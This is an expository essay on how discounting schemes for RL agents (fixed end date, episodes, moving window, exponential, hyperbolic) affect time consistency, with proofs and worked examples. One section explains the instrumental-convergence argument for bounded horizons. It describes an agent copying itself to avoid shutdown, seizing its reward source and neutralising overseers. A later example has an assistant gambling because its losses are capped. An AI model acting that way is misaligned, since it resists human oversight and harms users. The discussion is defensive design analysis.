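# Fixed horizons, moving horizons and discounting: which limits on an agent's concern for the future stay consistent over time

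## How an agent weighs the future, and how its plans can change

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers, such as a person saving for retirement or a program playing chess. Most choices have consequences spread over time, so a description of an agent has to include how much it cares about an outcome tomorrow compared with the same outcome next year. Some agents give later outcomes less weight, which economists call discounting. An agent has bounded concern if it gives little or no weight to outcomes after some point in the future.

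A designer can limit an artificial agent's concern for the future in several ways. The agent might care about everything up to a fixed date, always about just the next hour, or about the whole future with weights that shrink as the delay grows. When the agent has to act more than once, some of these limits let it do on Tuesday what it planned on Monday, while others lead it to change its plans repeatedly even though nothing unexpected has happened.

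### Rewards, policies and the discounted sum

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from rewards. At each numbered time step t, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward r(t), a number that measures how well that step went. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, illustrate this with a diner who chooses pizza or Chinese food every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same thing twice running. The best choice tonight depends on last night's dinner, so a policy has to take the history into account.

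A policy covers every possible history, so it already includes the agent's responses to surprises. Someone who plans to walk if it is dry and take the bus if it rains has not changed plans by taking the bus in the rain. Here, a change of plan means that the agent reaches a history and wants to do something other than what it had planned for that history.

To compare policies, the agent needs one number for each stream of rewards. The economist Paul Samuelson supplied the standard recipe in 1937: weight each reward by its delay and add up. In steps, the value at time k is

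V(k) = d(0)·r(k) + d(1)·r(k+1) + d(2)·r(k+2) + …

where d(n) is the weight on a reward n steps away. When rewards are uncertain, the agent uses their expected values. Samuelson's weights shrink by the same proportion with every step. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write them as (1/(1+ρ)) to the power n, with ρ as the discount rate. At 5 percent a year, a reward one year off counts for about 95 percent of the same reward today, and a reward ten years off for about 61 percent.

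Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson used the discounted sum as a step towards measuring utility from the way a person spreads income over a set period. Samuelson did not offer it as a theory of how people do or should choose, and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted it anyway largely because it was simple and looked like the formula for compound interest.

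Samuelson also noticed that, with his weights, a person who discounts afresh from each present moment makes the same decisions as a person who settles the whole plan at the start. This is false for most other weights.

Samuelson's model has a single list of weights, which the agent uses at every age. Lattimore and Hutter let the list change. They point out that children plan a few months ahead while adults think about retirement, and that a designer may want an artificial agent to grow more farsighted as it learns. Their weights have two indices: d(k,t) is how much the agent at time k cares about reward at time t. The value becomes

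V(k) = Σ d(k,t)·r(t), summing over all t from k onwards.

The weights form a table called the discount matrix, with one column for each time k at which the agent evaluates policies and one row for each date t at which a reward arrives. At time k the agent uses column k and ignores the entries for dates already past. Only the ratios between the remaining weights in that column affect what the agent does, because doubling all of them doubles the value of every policy and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

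The simplest agent finds the best policy under the current column of the matrix, takes that policy's next action, and then starts again with the next column. If the same policies are best under every column in every environment, the matrix is time-consistent, and the agent will later want to do what it now plans to do.

### Five schemes

An agent can weight rewards by their date or by their delay. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that with date-based weights, a reward on a given date has the same weight no matter when the agent evaluates it. Delay-based weights, also called sliding weights, depend only on the delay t − k between the current time k and the reward's time t, so the weight on a given date changes as the agent approaches it.

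An agent with a fixed end date m gives full weight to every step up to and including m and none to later steps: d(k,t) = 1 if t ≤ m, and 0 otherwise. Lattimore and Hutter call this a fixed lifetime and stop one step earlier, at t < m, which is only a difference of convention. The weights are date-based, and the agent has fewer steps left to care about as time passes.

An episode is a stretch of activity with a set end, after which a reset begins a new episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that at every step maximises the sum of rewards over the rest of the current episode. So d(k,t) = 1 if t falls in the same episode as k, and 0 otherwise. Within one episode this works just like a fixed end date, but when a new episode begins, its dates go from no weight to full weight.

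An agent with a moving window gives full weight to the next H steps, counted from its current step k: d(k,t) = 1 if t − k < H, and 0 otherwise. This window is also called a receding horizon or constant horizon. Hutter (2006) notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that chess programs often work this way, because looking only a fixed number of moves ahead keeps the search manageable.

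Exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting, multiplies the weight by the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so d(k,t) = γ^(t−k). This is Samuelson's scheme, with γ = 1/(1+ρ). Lattimore and Hutter write the weight by date, as γ^t. For any given planning time k, the two versions differ only by the constant factor γ^k, so they lead to the same choices. Exponential weights therefore count as both date-based and delay-based.

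Hyperbolic discounting uses d(k,t) = 1/(1 + κ(t−k)), where a larger κ means a more impatient agent. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

The table shows the weight the agent gives each date from 1 to 7, at time 1 and again at time 3. Each row is one column of a discount matrix. The settings are m = 6, episodes of four steps, H = 3, γ = 1/2 and κ = 1.

| Scheme | Seen from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
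|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | time 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | time 3 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated episodes | time 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | time 3 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving window | time 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | time 3 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | time 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| | time 3 | – | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
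| Hyperbolic | time 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| | time 3 | – | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The exponential agent gives a reward on date 3 twice as much weight as one on date 4, at both time 1 and time 3. For the hyperbolic agent, the ratio is 4 to 3 at time 1 and 2 to 1 at time 3. The agent with the moving window ignores date 4 at time 1, but at time 3 gives it as much weight as date 3.

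Exponential and hyperbolic weights never reach zero, so they set no strict limit on how far ahead an agent looks. A looser measure is the effective horizon, the distance within which nearly all of the agent's total weight lies. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.95, 99 percent of the weight lies within 90 steps. Hyperbolic weights have no effective horizon in this sense, because they add up to infinity, and the weight beyond any finite distance exceeds the weight within it.

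### A change of plan

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) gives an everyday example of inconsistency, in which someone plans to do a task in two hours, but an hour later plans to do it two hours from then.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduce the problem in *Time Consistent Discounting* with a standard example. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, many people choose the $110, since one more day hardly matters that far ahead. Thirty days later, the same choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and now they would rather have the $100.

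Hyperbolic weights produce this reversal when, for example, κ = 0.2 per day. In advance, the $100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3, so the agent plans to wait. On the day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 110/1.2, or about 91.7, so the agent takes the $100. Any κ above 0.1 per day gives the same result.

An exponential agent can't be exploited this way. The extra day multiplies the value of the later reward by γ whether that day is a month away or starts tonight, so on both occasions the agent prefers the $110 if γ is above 10/11 and the $100 if γ is below it.

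An agent can also change its plan in favour of waiting. Suppose it has a moving window of 31 days, counting today as the first. The $100 falls on the last day of the window and the $110 falls just outside it, so the agent plans to take the $100. Thirty days later, both dates are inside the window and count equally, so it takes the $110.

We know less about how often real people reverse themselves than the example suggests. Frederick and colleagues point out that the studies they cite for these reversals, in humans and in pigeons, measured both preferences at the same time. Human subjects preferred $100 now to $110 tomorrow, and also preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Researchers infer that these subjects would switch to the $100 if asked again a month later. This inference requires time invariance, meaning that a person's preferences, stated in delays, are the same whatever today's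 date is. The inference is much safer for an artificial agent whose designer programs in delay-based weights, because the agent is then time-invariant by construction and its later choice follows from the formula.

### Why limit concern at all

AI researchers have reason to want agents that care only about the near future, because such agents may have less motive to seek power. Cohen and colleagues start from the instrumental convergence thesis, that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power because power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. An agent that maximises reward over a long life might do best by seizing control of the source of its reward and neutralising anyone who could take it back. Their design removes this motive by having the agent care only about reward within an episode. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and can't affect the outside world until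 the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then it has received all the reward that counts, so gaining power outside couldn't add to it.

The length of the horizon matters even without a sealed room. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a minute and faces a 1 in 1,000 risk that someone will switch it off at the start. It can remove the risk by spending a minute on a precaution, such as copying itself to another machine. If it cares only about a ten-minute task, it gives up one unit of reward to save a hundredth of a unit on average. The loss and the average saving are equal at a horizon of 1,000 minutes, about 17 hours. For an agent with no horizon, the precaution is worth taking however small the risk, and so is gathering resources to guard against the next risk.

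Researchers disagree about how far this argument extends. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a well-known result by Turner and colleagues on agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to avoid states they can never leave, such as shutdown, because entering one removes their other options. But the paper finds that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for the next step, from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial additional assumptions before it supports fears of catastrophe.

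Even so, a short horizon weakens the incentive wherever it exists, and people who think the incentive is widespread accept this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats possible human override as a disadvantage for any agent whose goal takes time, whatever the goal is. It concedes that an agent never takes this disadvantage into account if its effective planning horizon is shorter than the time its goal takes.

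A designer choosing among the five schemes therefore needs to know how tightly each one limits the agent's concern for the future and whether the agent will keep that limit. A fixed end date gives no weight to what comes after it, while exponential weights leave a little at every distance. Whether the agent will keep the limit depends on whether its later columns agree with its earlier ones, for which Lattimore and Hutter proved an exact condition. If the agent can rewrite its own goals, it also depends on whether the agent would gain by removing the limit.

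## The condition for keeping to a plan

At every step, the agent moves on to a new column of its discount matrix. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly when this never changes its plans. A discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if, for every time k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k,t) = α(k)·d(1,t) for every date t from k onwards.

Ignoring dates already past, each later column has to be a rescaled copy of the first. With γ = 1/2, an exponential agent at time 1 gives dates 3, 4 and 5 the weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. At time 3 it gives them 1, 1/2 and 1/4, all four times as large, so α(3) = 4. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 doesn't meet this condition, because between time 1 and time 3 its weight on date 3 triples, from 1/3 to 1, while its weight on date 4 only doubles, from 1/4 to 1/2.

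Consistency requires an agent to keep to its plans in every environment. An agent whose matrix fails the test might therefore still keep to its plans all its life, if it never faces a choice that would make it change them.

Lattimore and Hutter restrict the environments a little. The agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of everything after date t must shrink towards zero as t grows. Weights with a finite sum always meet the last requirement. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so for them the theorem covers only environments in which the rewards themselves shrink towards zero.

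### The proof

One direction takes a line of algebra. Suppose the condition holds and the agent has reached time k. For any policy, let R(t) be the expected reward on date t if the agent follows that policy from here on. Then

V(k) = Σ d(k,t)·R(t) = α(k)·Σ d(1,t)·R(t), summing over all t from k onwards.

The sum on the right is the value of the same policy at this history under the time-1 weights. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the agent now wants what it wanted at time 1 for this situation. Rewards from before time k are the same whatever the agent does next, so they don't affect the ranking either.

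For the other direction, suppose the condition fails for some time k. Lattimore and Hutter then construct a choice on which the agent at time 1 and the agent at time k disagree. The agent has nothing to decide until time k, when it must choose between a reward r on date t1 and a reward of 1 on a later date t2.

The simplest failure occurs when a date has positive weight in one column and zero weight in the other. If the agent can choose between a reward of 1 on that date and nothing, only taking the reward is optimal under the first column, while both options are worth zero and therefore optimal under the second. The two columns have different sets of optimal policies, so the matrix is inconsistent.

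If the two columns give positive weight to exactly the same dates, the condition can fail only because some pair of dates has a different relative weight in each:

d(1,t2)/d(1,t1) ≠ d(k,t2)/d(k,t1).

Under the time-1 weights, the agent prefers the earlier reward when r·d(1,t1) is greater than d(1,t2), which means when r is greater than the ratio on the left. Under the time-k weights, it prefers the earlier reward when r is greater than the ratio on the right. Now set r halfway between the two ratios. The agent at one time prefers the earlier reward and at the other time prefers the later one, so it abandons its plan. (If r comes out above 1, because the agent cares more about the later date, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the permitted range and changes neither preference.)

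In a consistent matrix, therefore, the ratio d(k,t)/d(1,t) equals α(k) for every date t that still carries weight. If no date still carries weight, as when an agent has passed its fixed end date, α(k) can be any positive number.

The construction can be used to show that an agent is inconsistent. For the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1, the weight of date 4 relative to date 3 is 3/4 at time 1 and 1/2 at time 3, so r should be the midpoint, 5/8. At time 1, the reward of 5/8 on date 3 is worth about 0.21 and the reward of 1 on date 4 is worth 0.25, so the agent plans to wait. At time 3, they are worth 0.625 and 0.5, so the agent takes the smaller, earlier reward.

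In their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter use geometry for this step. They choose two rewards, r1 and r2, one for each date, so that the agent at time 1 is indifferent between them. In a plane with one axis for each date, the arrow of time-1 weights is then at right angles to the arrow (r1, −r2). A consistent agent must also be indifferent at time k, so its time-k weights are at right angles to the same arrow. Two arrows in a plane at right angles to a third lie along one line, so the time-1 and time-k weights are proportional.

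The theorem requires the condition to hold exactly, but Lattimore and Hutter also proved that small departures from it, such as rounding errors in a computer's weights, do the agent little harm. Lamont and colleagues tested exponential, hyperbolic and power-law weights on simulated agents, which behaved as the theory predicts when the planning algorithm had suitable settings.

### What the theorem implies for delay-based weights

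Suppose the agent uses the same list of weights w(0), w(1), w(2), … at every age, where w(n) is the weight on a reward n steps away. At time 1, dates 2, 3 and 4 have the weights w(1), w(2) and w(3). At time 2 they have w(0), w(1) and w(2). If the agent is consistent, its time-2 weights are a multiple α of its time-1 weights, so

w(0) = α·w(1), w(1) = α·w(2), w(2) = α·w(3), …

Each weight is 1/α times the one before it. If we write γ for 1/α, then w(n) = w(0)·γ^n, which is exponential discounting. No weight can exceed 1, so γ can't either, and an agent with γ = 1 doesn't discount. A moving window fails this condition at its edge, where a weight of 1 would have to equal α times 0.

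So exponential weights are the only delay-based weights that are time-consistent. Strotz (1955) had reached this result by a different argument in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz imagined a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over a period of continuous time. In the best plan, one more unit of consumption adds the same weighted satisfaction on every date, since otherwise the person could gain by moving consumption between dates. How steeply planned consumption rises or falls around a given date therefore depends on the proportional rate at which the weight is falling at that delay. When the person plans again later, the same date is closer, so the old plan remains best only if the weight falls at the same proportional rate at every delay, which only exponential weights do.

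Strotz called this the harmony case and explained it with calendar years. A person with exponential weights gives 1957 the same importance relative to 1958 whether they are deciding in 1956 or in 1957. If they decide in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958, they will therefore choose the same division when 1957 arrives.

### Consistent weights that aren't exponential

People often shorten Strotz's result to "only exponential discounting is consistent", which is false once the weights may depend on the date.

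Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study how well a program can infer people's goals from their behaviour if people don't discount exponentially. In their example, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (+30). Beforehand, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. After that, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home instead of exercising.

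They also describe exponential discounting as "the only form of discounting that is temporally consistent", citing Strotz and Lattimore and Hutter for the proof. This is correct for the discount functions they allow, which give each delay a weight that stays the same at every age. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers a much larger class, in which many other weights are consistent. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) goes further and credits Strotz with showing that "time-variant discount rates" lead to inconsistency. That is true of a rate that varies with the delay, but not of one that varies with the date.

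Strotz distinguished between looking forward to champagne on September 26 because the date is near and looking forward to it because it is his birthday. His whole argument about broken plans depends on nearness.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that any list of weights can serve as the first column of a consistent matrix, provided the agent keeps using that list at every later time. All consistent matrices arise in this way, up to a change of scale. Examples include a fixed end date and what they call power discounting, which gives date t the weight t^(−β) for some β above 1.

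Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, derives the same condition in continuous time. The weight must be the product of one factor that depends on the decision date and another that depends on the consumption date. Drouhin notes that Burness proved this for discount functions in 1976, but that the proof received very little notice.

In one of Drouhin's examples, an agent planning at time k gives a reward on date t the weight k/t. At time 1, its weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the same as those of the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1. At time 3, it gives dates 3, 4 and 5 the weights 1, 3/4 and 3/5, which are three times its earlier weights on those dates. The hyperbolic agent now gives those dates the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The two agents make identical plans at time 1, but only Drouhin's is sure to keep to them. Drouhin also describes a consistent agent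 who enjoys consumption more in summer and whose weights rise and fall with the seasons.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use this construction to train agents with hyperbolic weights. They count every delay from the start of the task and, at each later time, divide all the remaining weights by the weight of the current step. This only changes the scale of the weights, so the agent's later plans match its original one. But the policy must depend on the time, because the same situation can call for different actions early and late in the task. On Atari video games, their method did better than an earlier one by Fedus and colleagues that left out this dependence.

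The distinction matters for governments too. *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) compares the constant 2 percent a year that the US government uses to evaluate public projects with the UK's schedule, which is 3.5 percent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 percent for 31 to 75 years, and 2.5 percent beyond that.

Suppose these rates apply to each further year of delay, and officials in 2026 are choosing between a benefit of £100 million in 2066 and one of £103.2 million in 2067. The extra year is about 40 years away, where the rate is 3 percent, so they prefer to wait. In 2046 the extra year is only about 20 years away, where the rate is 3.5 percent, so their successors prefer the £100 million. If the lower rate instead began in a particular calendar year, such as 2057, officials in 2026 and 2046 would agree.

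Officials in 2046 may also have different tastes. Webb therefore uses comparisons that cancel out those tastes and show only how much the officials weight one period against another. Even if tastes change, a government that always applies the same delay-based schedule makes these comparisons consistently only if its discount rate is constant.

### Stationarity and time invariance

Much of the confusion comes from running together three properties of preferences. To see the difference, ask someone three questions about $100 and a larger sum a day later:

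- Today, what is the smallest sum tomorrow that you would take instead of $100 today? Call the answer x.
- Today, what is the smallest sum on day 31 that you would take instead of $100 on day 30? Call it y.
- On day 30, what is the smallest sum tomorrow that you would take instead of $100 today? Call it z.

Stationarity means x = y, because delaying both payments by the same amount makes no difference when the person judges at a single moment. Time invariance means x = z, because the delays are the same and the date of the judgment doesn't matter. Time consistency means y = z, because both answers concern the same two payments on the same two dates.

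Any two of these equations imply the third. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) proves this in general for single payments on given dates, and Millner and Heal's *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018) extends it to whole streams of consumption.

A discount matrix shows why the properties are closely tied. Suppose all its weights d(k,t) are positive, and let q(k,t) = d(k,t+1)/d(k,t), which is how much the agent at time k cares about date t+1 relative to date t. If the weights are time-consistent, q depends only on the date t. If they are time-invariant, q depends only on the delay t − k. If they are stationary, q depends only on k, the time of judging.

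Now suppose that q depends only on t and also only on t − k. Changing k while holding t fixed changes the delay but not q, so q must be constant. The other two pairs of properties lead to the same conclusion. Positive weights with any two of the properties are therefore exponential with a single γ, and have the third property as well. So a scheme can have all three properties, only one, or none.

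The familiar experiments with $100 and $110 compare x with y, so they test stationarity. When Halevy asked students all three questions, about half of those with inconsistent choices had stationary preferences.

Skalse and Abate's formal definition of consistency has the same gap. It compares two streams of rewards with the same two streams delayed, using one list of weights throughout. This condition is stationarity, which determines whether the agent will keep to its plans only because the agent uses the same list at every age.

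The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced stationarity in 1960, knew this. Millner and Heal quote him and two co-authors explaining in 1964 that their postulates were "concerned with only one ordering", the one that guides present decisions.

Some later economists were less careful and concluded that a group whose members discount at different rates can't plan consistently unless one member decides for everyone. Millner and Heal show that this conclusion depends on assuming time invariance.

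Suppose two people value every payment alike but discount it by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 a year, and have an equal say at the start. Together they weight a payment t years away in proportion to 0.9^t + 0.5^t. If they have an equal say again each year, they apply the same weights counting from that year, and the group changes its plans because the weights don't decline exponentially. The group stays consistent if it keeps the weight it originally gave each date. In effect, this gives the patient member a growing share of the say, reaching about 95 percent after five years.

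Whether that is fair depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who receive equal shares of an inheritance at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more than Bertha. A planner with time-invariant preferences ignores the past and takes some of Bertha's savings to make the sisters equal again, while a time-consistent planner leaves the original division alone. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with the time-consistent planner. But they think time invariance may better describe how successive generations decide how much of a country's oil to extract, since each generation decides afresh.

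Stationarity can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with impatience. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes someone who likes a glass of wine, but not every day. This person had no wine yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will have some in nine days. They want wine today but not in ten days, because they will have had a glass the day before. The preference reverses when the choice is delayed, so it isn't stationary. It is still consistent over time, because on day ten the person will be glad to go without, as planned.

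Schwarz uses the case to object to Halevy's framework. On day ten the person turns down wine "today", though ten days earlier they wanted wine "today". The framework counts this as a failure of time invariance, even though the person's taste for wine hasn't changed. Halevy writes that the framework doesn't assume that each payment can be valued separately from what comes before and after it, but Schwarz argues that it tacitly does.

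I think the objection is right about wine, but it only slightly weakens the results on discount matrices, which allow rewards to depend on the history. Lattimore and Hutter's diner, for example, gets a smaller reward for a second pizza in a row. A wine drinker can likewise get a smaller reward for a second glass, discount exponentially, and still skip the wine on day ten.

### When γ changes with age

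A designer could accidentally give an agent preferences that are stationary at each moment but inconsistent over time. Suppose the designer wants the agent to become more farsighted with experience and raises its γ as it ages, so that d(k,t) = γ(k)^(t−k). Every column is exponential, so the preferences are stationary, but the rising γ makes them inconsistent.

Suppose γ is 0.5 at time 1 and 0.9 at time 3, and the agent will have to choose between a reward of 0.7 at time 3 and a reward of 1 at time 4. At time 1, it gives time 4 half the weight of time 3, so it plans to take the 0.7. At time 3, the later reward is worth 0.9 to it, so it waits instead.

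The designer can avoid this by assigning each γ to a particular time step and giving the agent the whole schedule from the start. At date 1, the agent uses 0.5 for the step from date 1 to date 2 but already uses 0.9 for the step from date 3 to date 4, so it plans to wait and later follows that plan.

Power discounting works the same way. With β = 2, date 2 counts for a quarter as much as date 1, while date 11 counts for about 83 percent as much as date 10. The agent looks further ahead as it ages, but its relative weights on any two dates never change. But the designer must settle the schedule in advance, and can't raise γ later in response to the agent doing well.

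### How the schemes compare

The table gives the properties of each scheme.

| Scheme | Weight d(k,t) | Time-consistent | Stationary | Time-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | yes | yes | yes |
| No discounting | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed end date | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | yes | no | no |
| Power | t^(−β) | yes | no | no |
| A different γ for each step | γ(k)·γ(k+1)·…·γ(t−1) | yes | no | no |
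| Moving window | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | no | no | yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | no | no | yes |
| A γ that changes with age | γ(k)^(t−k) | no | yes | no |
| Repeated episodes | 1 if t is in the same episode as k, otherwise 0 | no | no | no |

A fixed end date isn't stationary because delaying two rewards equally can push the later one past the end. It isn't time-invariant either, since a reward three steps away counts early in the agent's life but may not near the end.

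These properties also affect how easily a program can find the best policy. Most reinforcement learning methods rely on Bellman's recursion, which values a plan by adding the next reward to the discounted value of the rest of the plan. This works only if the agent will later rank the ways of continuing as it ranks them now. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, write the requirement as

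D(s,t) = D(s,u)·D(u,t) for all times s ≤ u ≤ t,

where D(s,t) is the weight at time s on date t, scaled so that the present always has weight 1. Dividing by D(s,u), where that isn't zero, gives Lattimore and Hutter's condition again, with the weights at time u a multiple of those at time s. If the weights meet this requirement but aren't time-invariant, the recursion still works, though the program needs a policy that depends on the time. If they don't meet it, the recursion breaks down.

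Repeated episodes fail all three tests, but their inconsistency is unusually mild. With episodes of four steps, the agent gives dates 5 to 8 no weight at time 1 and full weight at time 5, and rescaling the weights cannot produce that change. But its actions at time 5 can affect only rewards from date 5 onwards, and at time 1 it didn't care about any of those, so it had no earlier preference about those actions to go against. An agent with a moving window does go against its earlier preferences, as when it plans to take the $100 and then waits for the $110.

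## A fixed end date, and episodes that repeat

An agent with a fixed end date counts every reward up to step m in full and ignores all later rewards. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives its agents a lifetime of this kind to keep their plans consistent over time.

The end date also gives the agent a place to start planning. At the last step only one reward still counts, so the agent just compares its immediate options. Once it knows what every situation is worth at the last step, it can work out the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. Let V(s,n) be the largest expected total reward that the agent can still collect from situation s with n steps left. Then V(s,0) = 0 for every s, and

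V(s,n) = the maximum over actions of [expected reward now + expected V(s′,n−1)],

where s′ is the situation that the action leads to. This is Bellman's recursion with the number of remaining steps as an extra input.

### A plan for three steps

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small game that shows why the extra input matters. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave state B, and every step it spends there gives a reward of -1. With three steps to play, the agent fills in this table from the top row down.

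| Steps left | Value of being in B | Staying in A | Jumping from A | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | jump |
| 2 | −2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | stay |
| 3 | −3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | stay |

So the agent plans to stay, stay again and then jump, for a total of 1. When it plans again at step 2, it has two steps left and needs only the first two rows. It gets the same numbers as before, because the rows don't depend on when the agent calculates them. It therefore stays at step 2 and jumps at step 3, as planned. With any fixed end date, each step forward removes one row from the table and adds none, so the agent has already worked out every later choice.

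The best action in A depends on the time left, so a policy based only on the state can't play the game well. With three steps, an agent that can't observe the time left does best by never jumping, which earns it nothing.

Pardo and colleagues found that many popular benchmarks had this fault, with a time limit that the agent couldn't observe. They added the remaining time to the input of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and compared this version with the standard one on 19 simulated control tasks. The time-aware version learned better and more steadily. The difference was greatest without discounting, when the standard version often failed badly. On a task of balancing a pole, the time-aware agent learned that the reward it could still expect fell as time ran out, while the standard agent learned a single average value.

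Agents with a fixed end date can learn to ignore what happens after it. A simulated one-legged robot, rewarded mainly for moving forward, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it a little extra distance but would have left it lying on the ground if the simulation had continued.

### Taking risks near the end

An agent can also become bolder or more careful as its end date approaches, without ever changing its plan. In another game from Pardo and colleagues, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 chance of causing a crash, which ends the game.

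Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for queueing. With two steps left, queueing now and overtaking later if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking at once gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, assuming the car stays where it is when it neither advances nor crashes. So the agent queues first and overtakes only on the last step, if necessary, as it planned.

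The length of the horizon has a stronger effect when an agent can run out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can't lose more than they have and must stop if their budget reaches zero. In one of its games, the player starts with $1 and chooses a coin each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins $10 or loses $10 with equal probability.

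If the player could go into debt and keep playing, it would choose silver in every round, since gold pays nothing on average. But because the player can't lose more than it has, gold is the better choice in the last round if it has less than $8. With $2, for example, it expects to finish with $3 by choosing silver and $6 by choosing gold, because gold leads to either $12 or nothing.

For a game of three rounds, the player works backward as before:

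- Choosing silver first leaves $2 with two rounds to go, and the best play from there finishes with $6.50 on average.
- Choosing gold first leaves either nothing or $11. From $11 the best play finishes with $13.75 on average, so the gamble is worth half of that, about $6.88.

The player therefore starts with gold. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time finishes with $11. Starting with gold still carries an even chance of ruin. A player who wins does best by choosing silver in the other nine rounds and finishes with $20, so the gamble is worth only $10 on average. The player now starts with silver, because the longer game makes staying in play more valuable.

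Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of this. Close to the end, an agent with a small enough budget chooses the action with the best possible gains, regardless of the possible losses. With a long horizon, it tends to accept lower rewards for even a small increase in its chance of survival. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward at any horizon.

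The researchers also gave the coin game to five language models released in 2024 and 2025. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer at once. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. The researchers used only a handful of prompts and offer the results as an illustration, not a measurement.

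The effect matters when a person bears losses that the agent doesn't. In another of their examples, an AI assistant has one answer left to give, and the user will leave after losing 10 more points of satisfaction. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. The assistant can lose at most 10 points before the conversation ends, so it counts either loss as 10. It therefore calculates averages of 8 and 9, and gives the extremely detailed answer.

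Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 wouldn't help, because the assistant would still lose only 10. The designer instead has to make some safer action more rewarding, which reliably prevents the bad outcome only if that action can't lead to it. So shortening an agent's horizon to limit its ambitions may make it more reckless, if its losses are capped and it has little left to lose.

### Making the agent stop

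Once an agent reaches its end date, all its actions are worth zero to it, so it has no reason to prefer shutting down to carrying on. Lattimore and Hutter exclude this case from their formal definition, which requires an agent always to give positive weight to at least one present or future date.

A designer who wants the agent to stop can add a second reward function that begins when the task ends. Let (τ, R) stand for a reward function R that applies for τ steps. Joining (τ1, R1) and (τ2, R2) gives a reward function for τ1 + τ2 steps that uses R1 for the first τ1 steps and then R2, with R2's steps counted from its own start. The designer can join any number of functions this way.

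The result is still one list of rewards with one fixed end date, so the agent's plans are consistent. The agent knows from the start when the rewards will switch, and plans for both parts together.

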